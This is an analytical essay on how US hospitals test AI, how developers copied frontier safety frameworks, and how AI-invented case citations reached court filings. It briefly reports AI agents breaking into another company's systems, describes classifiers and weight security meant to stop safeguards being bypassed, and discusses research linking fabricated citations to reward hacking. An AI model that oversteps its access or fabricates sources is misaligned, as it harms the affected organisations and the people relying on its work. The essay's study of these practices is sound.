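*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The survey ran from April to October 2025 with a response rate of 55%, and the analysis covers 2,203 hospitals. The most common use, at 73% of all hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

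Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, reported a share of 32% for 2024, but they counted only tools built into the records system, whereas the 77% includes separate tools. The comparable share for 2025 is 61%, nearly double the 2024 figure and slightly above the 56% that hospitals' own plans had implied.

Richwine and colleagues give the 2025 figure for predictive AI use as 66% in the text of their results, but as 69% in their table and conclusion. The higher figure is probably right, because 66% of hospitals used both predictive and generative AI, and another 3% used predictive AI alone. Neither figure shows that use fell from 71% in 2024, because the AHA had reworded the question, and the 2025 analysis seems to count "don't know" as not using AI, while the 2024 figure left those answers out.

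As of early December 2026, there seem to be no national figures on how hospitals evaluate generative tools. Richwine and colleagues report adoption, sources and uses, but not testing. The existing survey question would also be a poor fit for these tools. A hospital can compare a sepsis alert with what happened to the patient a few days later, but to judge a drafted note, someone has to compare it with the recording and decide which errors matter. If a reviewer reads 200 notes and finds three serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. Each software update could also change that rate.

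The closest evidence comes from Everson and colleagues, who compared hospitals already using generative AI in 2024 (early users) with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that had carried out all three checks (accuracy, bias and later monitoring) on most or all of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be early users than hospitals that did only one of the checks, after adjusting for size, ownership, records vendor and other characteristics. Hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to be early users than those that did one.

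The first hospitals to adopt generative AI were often not the best prepared to test it. Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals with thorough checks could have adopted it early but wanted more evidence, and that a hospital's records vendor affected early adoption more than its ability to evaluate models. In 2024, 49% of Epic's hospital customers used generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's. Thorough checking seems to have delayed adoption rather than prevented it, since another 40% of the hospitals with all three checks planned to start within the year. It is unknown whether they used the delay for testing.

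A lack of resources limited hospitals' use of generative tools less than their use of predictive ones. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were eight percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025. The gap for generative AI was three points and could be due to chance. The hospitals least able to evaluate a model can now buy a note-writing tool almost as easily as a university hospital can.

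### Which pressures fit the dates

Several American agencies divide responsibility for regulating hospital AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale, while the health information technology office certifies records software. Many predictive tools in records systems are not regulated as devices. The Biden administration tried to fill this gap with two rules. One obliges vendors of certified records software to tell customers how they validated a predictive tool and what they did to reduce bias. The other, under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, required hospitals and other care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use.

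Hospitals can also follow voluntary guidance. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published a blueprint for trustworthy AI in 2023. It later worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, on guidance that calls for multidisciplinary governance teams, controls in proportion to risk, and continuous monitoring (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*).

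| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Study finds racial bias in a widely used health algorithm |
| June 2021 | Michigan researchers publish their test of Epic's sepsis model |
| March to August 2023 | First survey with questions on evaluation |
| Early 2024 | Vendor transparency rule published |
| April 2024 | Anti-discrimination rule issued |
| April to September 2024 | Second survey |
| January 2025 | Vendor transparency rule takes effect |
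| 2025 | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance |

By mid-2023, 80% of hospitals that used AI checked some models for accuracy, and 73% checked some for bias. Neither federal rule was final then, so neither can explain why most of these hospitals began. Incidents may have prompted them, since the 2019 study and the Michigan test both came early enough. The 2019 study showed that an algorithm had underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it predicted the cost of their care and they had less access to care. But nobody asked hospitals about evaluation before 2023, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Hospitals also employ quality improvement staff and lawyers who worry about liability, who would have had reasons to want clinical models tested even without a scandal.

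The growth between the two surveys fits the federal rules better, because hospitals could have prepared for the rules before they took effect. The share of hospitals that checked most of their models rose more for bias (13 points) than for accuracy (eight), but checks for bias also had more room to grow. Of the hospitals that did not check most of their models in 2023, the equivalent of 23% had started to do so for bias by 2024, and 22% for accuracy. Such similar proportions are not what one would expect from the anti-discrimination rule.

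The results for independent hospitals also make it harder to attribute the growth in checks to the coming rules. The anti-discrimination rule covered these hospitals too, yet their checks for bias rose by only one point, compared with 16 points in hospital groups. The vendor rule applied to certified records software in general, but the growth was concentrated among Epic's customers. If the coming rules had an effect, it was mainly on organisations that already had committees and data staff. Imitation among large hospital groups, or a general tightening of checks as generative AI arrived, would produce the same pattern without any rule.

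The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI came too late to have contributed to any of the measured growth, although the coalition's earlier blueprint could have. Guidance of this kind may also widen the gap between hospitals. Hussein and colleagues reviewed frameworks for AI in healthcare and found that the frameworks tended to be written for large academic health systems with their own data scientists and statisticians.

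The vendor rule cannot replace local testing, even where vendors follow it fully. Epic had a fact sheet for its first sepsis model, but a test on Michigan's own patients revealed the problem. Disclosure can still help a hospital decide what to test, for instance by showing that a vendor developed a model on much younger patients. But the rule doesn't cover models that hospitals build themselves, which half of the hospitals using AI had in 2024.

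Hospitals answered in 2023 and 2024, so their answers cannot have been affected by any later weakening or repeal of the two rules, or by President Trump revoking the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025. Another round of the evaluation questions would show more about why independent hospitals lag behind hospital groups. If independent hospitals caught up after the vendor rule took effect, they had probably lacked information from vendors. If their share checking for bias stayed near 31% while the share in hospital groups kept rising, the main obstacle is more likely a shortage of staff, money and patients.

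## Safety frameworks among AI developers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's public plan for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and for responding if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, when no law required one. By the spring of 2025, eleven other developers had published their own. Because each developer could read what its rivals had promised, frameworks are the clearest case of possible imitation in AI safety, though governments and outside advisers also encouraged developers to adopt them.

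### One threshold from test to safeguard

A safety framework sets out a dangerous ability, a way to test for it, a threshold, and the safeguards a company must have once a model reaches that threshold. For example, a model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

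METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) how Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for this kind of ability. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions.

Interpreting such tests takes a lot of judgement. Suppose ten novices with only a search engine get 25% of the steps in a plan right on average, and ten others who also have the model get 60%. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 54 points. The policy sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" gain, so the company has to decide whether a gain in that range qualifies.

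Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic promises to apply at least its "ASL-3" protections. Separate programs called classifiers screen for dangerous requests and answers, and trusted users can get an exemption. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

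Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons. This part of the frameworks has therefore changed what companies do, but it is also easy to follow, since a company that adds a filter can still release its model.

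### Who published, and when

| Date | Developers that published a framework |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| July and August 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI (draft) |

Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

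According to METR, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework by December 2025. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of them may have had internal plans. Mistral, for example, signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework but lets the developer send it to regulators without publishing it in full.

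Five companies published safety frameworks in the first 16 months, and seven more did so in roughly the next three months. Such a jump is much more likely with a deadline than with imitation alone. xAI published only a draft by the deadline, missed its own May 2025 target for the final version, and published it in August.

### What later companies copied and changed

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

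| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

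The elements found in every framework commit companies to fairly little, since almost any existing filter or committee would satisfy them. Only six frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both development and deployment, although every signer at Seoul had promised to halt both if necessary.

Only the same six have all nine elements. The first three companies to publish had all nine, and the nine later ones averaged 6.9. The practice seems to have become less complete as it spread, much as later hospitals adopted a standard version of total quality management. However, METR first drew up its list in August 2024, apparently from the first three frameworks, so those three were bound to do well on it.

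The wording of the thresholds is better evidence of copying. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's concerns "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Microsoft, like Anthropic, gives "STEM education" as an example, while G42 refers to someone with only introductory experience in biology. But each company made changes. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that gives the same help as a rival's existing model can therefore still exceed OpenAI's threshold, but may not exceed Meta's.

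Companies also chose different dangers to address. Meta and G42 left out the automation of AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Its framework may suit its products better than a copy of Anthropic's, but it shares little besides a label with the other companies' frameworks.

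*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%.

The gap between 18% and 54% would be much smaller if companies readily copied the best of each other's work. The gap is widest for governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. G42 has a management risk committee and commits to yearly external audits, OpenAI has a strong advisory group, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. These arrangements are public and need no new science, yet few companies have copied them. Early adopters did not always score higher either. Google DeepMind,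 the third to publish, scored 12% on governance, while G42, which published in early 2025, scored 38%.

The low totals partly reflect the choice of benchmark. Stelling's team works at SaferAI, which helped devise it, and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. The scores also measure what a document commits a company to, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a result that depends little on the benchmark.

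### Imitation or a shared cause

Staff at the leading developers know each other, take advice from the same people and deal with the same governments. Any of these could make the companies' frameworks similar even if no company set out to copy another. Similarly, Lederle's marketing reached every doctor who might have been influencing a colleague, so it could have led them to prescribe the same drug without that influence.

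The Seoul deadline is the best explanation for when most companies published. All twelve companies that published a framework signed the Seoul commitments, while Apple and Alibaba did neither. This is weaker evidence than it looks that signing led companies to publish, since a company willing to publish a framework had little reason not to sign. The three earliest publishers cannot have been responding to Seoul, although governments may have influenced them too. OpenAI announced in October 2023, just before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, that it was working on a framework. The fact that OpenAI published three months after Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

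METR's influence is probably one reason the frameworks share a similar form. METR introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had published a framework, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

People also carry ideas between employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, joined Anthropic in May 2024. According to the credits of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California emergency office that receives developers' incident reports. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure because it works through a shared profession.

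Expected laws are a less convincing explanation for the jump in early 2025. The EU's AI Act had entered into force, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in September 2024. Companies may still have hoped that voluntary frameworks would shape or prevent later rules.

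Some direct testimony suggests that AI developers imitate each other's safety practices. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes how the company encourages imitation. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Amodei has an interest in this account because it justifies building frontier models in order to influence others. But the mechanism is plausible where companies compete for a few thousand researchers. It differs from copying out of uncertainty because a rival that does nothing risks losing staff.

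I think the summit mainly determined when companies published, and the early frameworks and METR's advice determined the documents' form. To separate Anthropic's influence from METR's, a researcher could compare each company's drafts with what METR had sent it, but those exchanges are mostly private.

### Voluntary practice becomes law

The EU completed its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signers can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. These duties are separate from those for deployers, which have been postponed. The safety chapter requires signers to give the EU's AI Office a framework and to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic's first policy already had much the same structure. Meta, whose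 framework had all nine of METR's elements, refused to sign and has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, took a looser approach. According to the California State Assembly, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. It lists subjects the framework must address, including thresholds, but lets each developer set the thresholds. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

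California's SB 53 grew out of developers' voluntary practice and expert advice. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* traces the main provisions to a working group that the governor convened after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. Companies had less reason to object to a requirement to publish and follow their own safety plans, since most of those affected already had one.

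Governments then imitated each other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues credit California's law, SB 53, with inspiring the other two.

Requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to test models "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model monthly. The fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €10 billion would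 risk a fine of up to €300 million.

### What has changed under the new rules

The EU's rules for these developers have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. Most large developers had a framework before either took effect, so the number of frameworks does not measure what the rules achieved.

Companies now write some documents for regulators. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. This makes the voluntary promises easier to change, because the legal duty to follow a framework presumably applies to the compliance document. Since early 2026 Anthropic has also published regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Williams and Freund consider them a real gain in transparency,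 but note that the reports' content appears broadly similar to what SB 53 and the EU code require companies to report to the authorities. Some apparently voluntary leadership on safety may therefore be legal compliance.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in the law's first major test, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold. Even if most developers comply, the state may therefore learn little about the incidents that worry people most.

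California has responded by moving away from company-written rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations from November that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. If the proposals pass, outsiders will check developers against a common standard, which is closer to how bank examiners worked under the 2011 guidance.

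Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how thoroughly developers tested their models before and after these rules. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could enforce its duties. Scoring new versions on the same 65 criteria would at least show whether the documents have improved.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The best evidence on whether developers keep their safety commitments concerns an earlier set, which sixteen companies made voluntarily to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These covered matters such as outside testing, watermarking and security. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public conduct against them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the results as inconsistent, strongest on measures such as watermarking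 and weakest on protecting model weights.

The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A zero means that Wang's team found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the scores are a poor guide to how well companies protect their weights. They do show that outsiders cannot verify the promise to secure weights, which appears in 11 of the 12 frameworks.

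Companies can also meet a safety commitment late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model's safety documentation some weeks later. Under a framework that requires a report at "deployment", the developer decides when deployment has happened.

AI developers became less open overall in the year when most frameworks appeared. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, which added questions and companies. xAI and Midjourney, the new companies with the lowest scores, got 14 each. Without them, the average for the remaining 11 companies would be about 45, so they explain only part of the fall. Harder questions might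 explain more of it.

The index covers training data, computing power and the effects of products as well as safety, so a company can publish a framework and still score badly. IBM, which signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework, scored 95. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, companies that imitate each other move towards the average, and a company that discloses more than its rivals has little reason to continue.

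### Permission to match weaker rivals

Several frameworks allow a developer to lower its safeguards if competitors lack them. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's version of this clause widened. The 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it if another developer had passed or would soon pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

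OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies also faced the same competition, so the order in which their clauses appeared is weak evidence of copying. The clauses' combined effect matters more than their origin. Suppose ten developers have such clauses, and each has a 5% chance per year of dropping a safeguard for its own reasons. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40%, and the other nine may then follow. The clauses allow this but don't require it, and OpenAI's conditions would slow it down. Still, the clauses make the stability of each developer's safeguards depend on the least committed company.

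There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival's unprotected model already helps people build weapons, a second company's filter prevents little harm, and that company may lose customers and influence by using it. But each company judges for itself how much its own model adds to the danger, and has a commercial interest in finding that it adds little.

Other revisions in 2025 narrowed some frameworks and expanded others. OpenAI's April version removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May to exclude some sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that readers often could not tell a sensible correction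 from a retreat because there was no record of changes. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that a company that paused alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Some protections that Anthropic had promised to adopt on its own, such as security strong enough to resist theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic previously started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

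Anthropic kept its existing protections and also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. This clause for imitating stronger practice will probably take effect less often than the clauses for imitating weaker practice. Anyone can test whether a released model answers dangerous questions, whereas strong internal security is mostly invisible to competitors.

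Williams and Freund came to see the revision as mildly positive, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would not follow. They worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to loosen their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. It is hard to establish whether any have done so, since no published comparison of the twelve frameworks seems to postdate the change. Frequent revisions add to the difficulty. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

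A model or trend meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had stated in its safety document for a new model that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's overall direction. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to better monitoring, security research and an outside review of the Risk Report, but not to an automatic halt.

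Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause covers only general release, so the company could still train new models or use them internally. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic did part of what its old policy had described, although no rule required it to. Competitors can now copy this costly step or take advantage of it, and their next releases will be better evidence of how much AI developers imitate each other than new frameworks would be.

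## Invented citations in court filings

Outsiders can read an AI developer's safety framework but can rarely tell whether the developer follows it. When a lawyer's brief cites a court decision that an AI tool invented, the failure is public. The ruling usually names the lawyer, anyone can understand the mistake, and the judge often imposes a fine. If organisations learn from each other's incidents, lawyers should have learned quickly from these cases.

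### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022 over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late, and on 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers replied with a document that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the document. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, read it for style and signed it without looking at any of the cases it cited.

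Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. The judge could not find several of them either, and ordered Mata's side to produce copies. They submitted excerpts, which were also fake. One began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's claim that an airline had kept him off an overbooked flight. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to each judge falsely credited with one of the opinions. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the mistake promptly.

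Schwartz did check at least one of the cases. He knew of free websites for looking up decisions, and he searched for the case but could not find it. He told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up," and said he had stood by the case because he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access.

### Why models invent cases

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so when a legal argument calls for a citation, it can produce a perfectly formatted one whether or not the case exists. Models seem to become more prone to this mainly when they are trained on example answers, which teach them what an answer should look like. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) measured fabrication rates in three families of models at successive stages of training. The rates were between 3% and 9% before the models were trained to follow instructions. They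 rose steeply after training on example answers and changed little in later stages.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 17% chance of containing at least one fake at the 1.23% rate, and a 64% chance at the 6.57% rate.

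The safety practice is to open every cited case before filing and read enough to confirm that it supports the point. Spot checks are a poor substitute. If one of a filing's 19 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks five at random will miss it 74% of the time. Confirming that 15 cases exist takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, but reading the relevant parts of them can take half a day, which may be most of the time the AI tool saved.

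### Standing orders and Opinion 512

Judges reacted faster than anyone else. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order about three weeks before Castel imposed the fine (Casady, 2023, *Judge Starr’s AI Order Draws Praise*). The order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

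Other courts thought that the existing rules were enough. Lawyers in federal court already vouch for their filings by signing them, and LoDuca had signed his under penalty of perjury. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected a proposed rule on AI in June 2024, after many lawyers objected that it would duplicate existing duties (Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024)). The court warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence (Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*).

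On 29 July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' association, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, quotes the opinion as saying that a lawyer who submits a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. The opinion is advisory, and a lawyer short of time could decide that very little checking is appropriate.

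The rules that followed are numerous but uneven. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* found only a handful of new federal orders in part of 2025. Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, lists 756 entries on AI in drafting. Across the whole tracker, 161 entries require disclosure or verification, while 402 only suggest caution. The tracker mixes general rules with rulings in single cases, so it does not show how many courts have a rule. Only one trial district in North Carolina had an order on AI by April 2026, according to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. Florida, by contrast, has changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that the cited authorities exist (UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*).

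A certificate repeats a promise that the lawyer already makes by signing the filing. It may remind the lawyer to check, but it can also become a formality, like the surgical checklists that Ontario hospitals reported using in nearly every operation. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers will certify that AI tools are unreliable and then cite invented cases anyway.

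Nobody seems to have measured whether certificates work. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so a researcher could compare filings under judges who require certificates with filings under judges who don't. Sanctions are too rare to measure the effect, but the researcher could look up every citation in a random sample of briefs. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case and certificates halved that share, about 4,700 briefs from each group would be enough to detect the difference.

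### The number of recorded cases

The best count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, typically fake citations. It excludes fakes that no court discussed and, with a few exceptions, allegations.

| Date in 2026 | Cases recorded worldwide |
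|---|---|
| Early April | More than 1,200 |
| 9 June | 1,598 |
| 10 October | 2,184 |
| 23 November | 2,334 |

The total can only rise, so the number per quarter shows the trend better. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. In April he had still described the rate as increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

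Part of the fall may come from delays in recording. Going by the quarterly figures, about 1,400 of the cases now in the database date from before April, but Charlotin had counted only a little over 1,200 at the start of that month, so perhaps 200 had not yet reached him. If about 100 cases are missing today, that would be enough to bring the fourth quarter up to the third quarter's pace. The drop from 462 to 376 is more reliable because the third quarter had been over for nearly two months, though late additions could shrink it.

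Licensed lawyers were involved in 496 of the 1,598 cases in the June count, or 31%, according to American Legal Blogger (2026). The rest mainly involved people representing themselves, who often cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database. AI may be the only help available to them, and neither Opinion 512 nor a law firm's training covers them.

### Rates per case and per user

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of 955 American incidents with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and estimates one incident per 41,000 cases. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers and has an interest in a low estimate, but it acknowledges that courts miss some fake citations and that the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI. If AI helped to draft filings in a tenth of the cases, and courts noticed a tenth of the fakes, the rate among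 those cases would be about one in 410.

Estimates of AI use are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. This figure is meant to be conservative, based on a method calibrated on filings known to contain invented citations, but one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that AI was used in 13.9% of complaints that self-represented people wrote without a standard form in two broad groups of federal cases. The complaints with signs of AI use contained more citations than the others and came disproportionately from first-time filers, who had no mistakes in earlier filings to learn from.

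The number of recorded cases can therefore rise even as filers become more careful. If AI-assisted filings tripled, the share containing a fake citation halved, and courts noticed fakes twice as often, recorded cases would triple. Detection has almost certainly improved, since Charlotin now uses automated searches and receives tips. If AI use kept growing during 2026 while recorded cases fell, the rate of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the number of cases.

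### Firm policies and checking tools

Data on law firms' practices are poor. An interviewee told TechNewsWorld that fewer than 20% of firms had a formal AI policy and that over 68% of legal professionals had used an unapproved AI tool in the past year. These figures are second-hand. The first looks very low beside the 98% of large American companies with a policy in EY's poll, but most law firms are tiny, and a lawyer who works alone has little reason to write a policy. No survey seems to have measured how often lawyers open the cases they cite, which is the most important figure.

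*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes better tools for checking citations, which the nonprofit Free Law Project provides for free. These tools compare citations with real court records. A simple lookup of this kind can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but not whether a real case supports the argument.

AI systems that attempt the harder check still raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in about a quarter of the citations in a test set of old briefs. GPT-5, with access to case databases, caught 84% of the errors, but judging by its overall score, only about four in ten of its warnings were right. The share of correct warnings would be even lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. Newer models may do better, but lawyers who have dismissed many false warnings will be tempted to dismiss later ones too.

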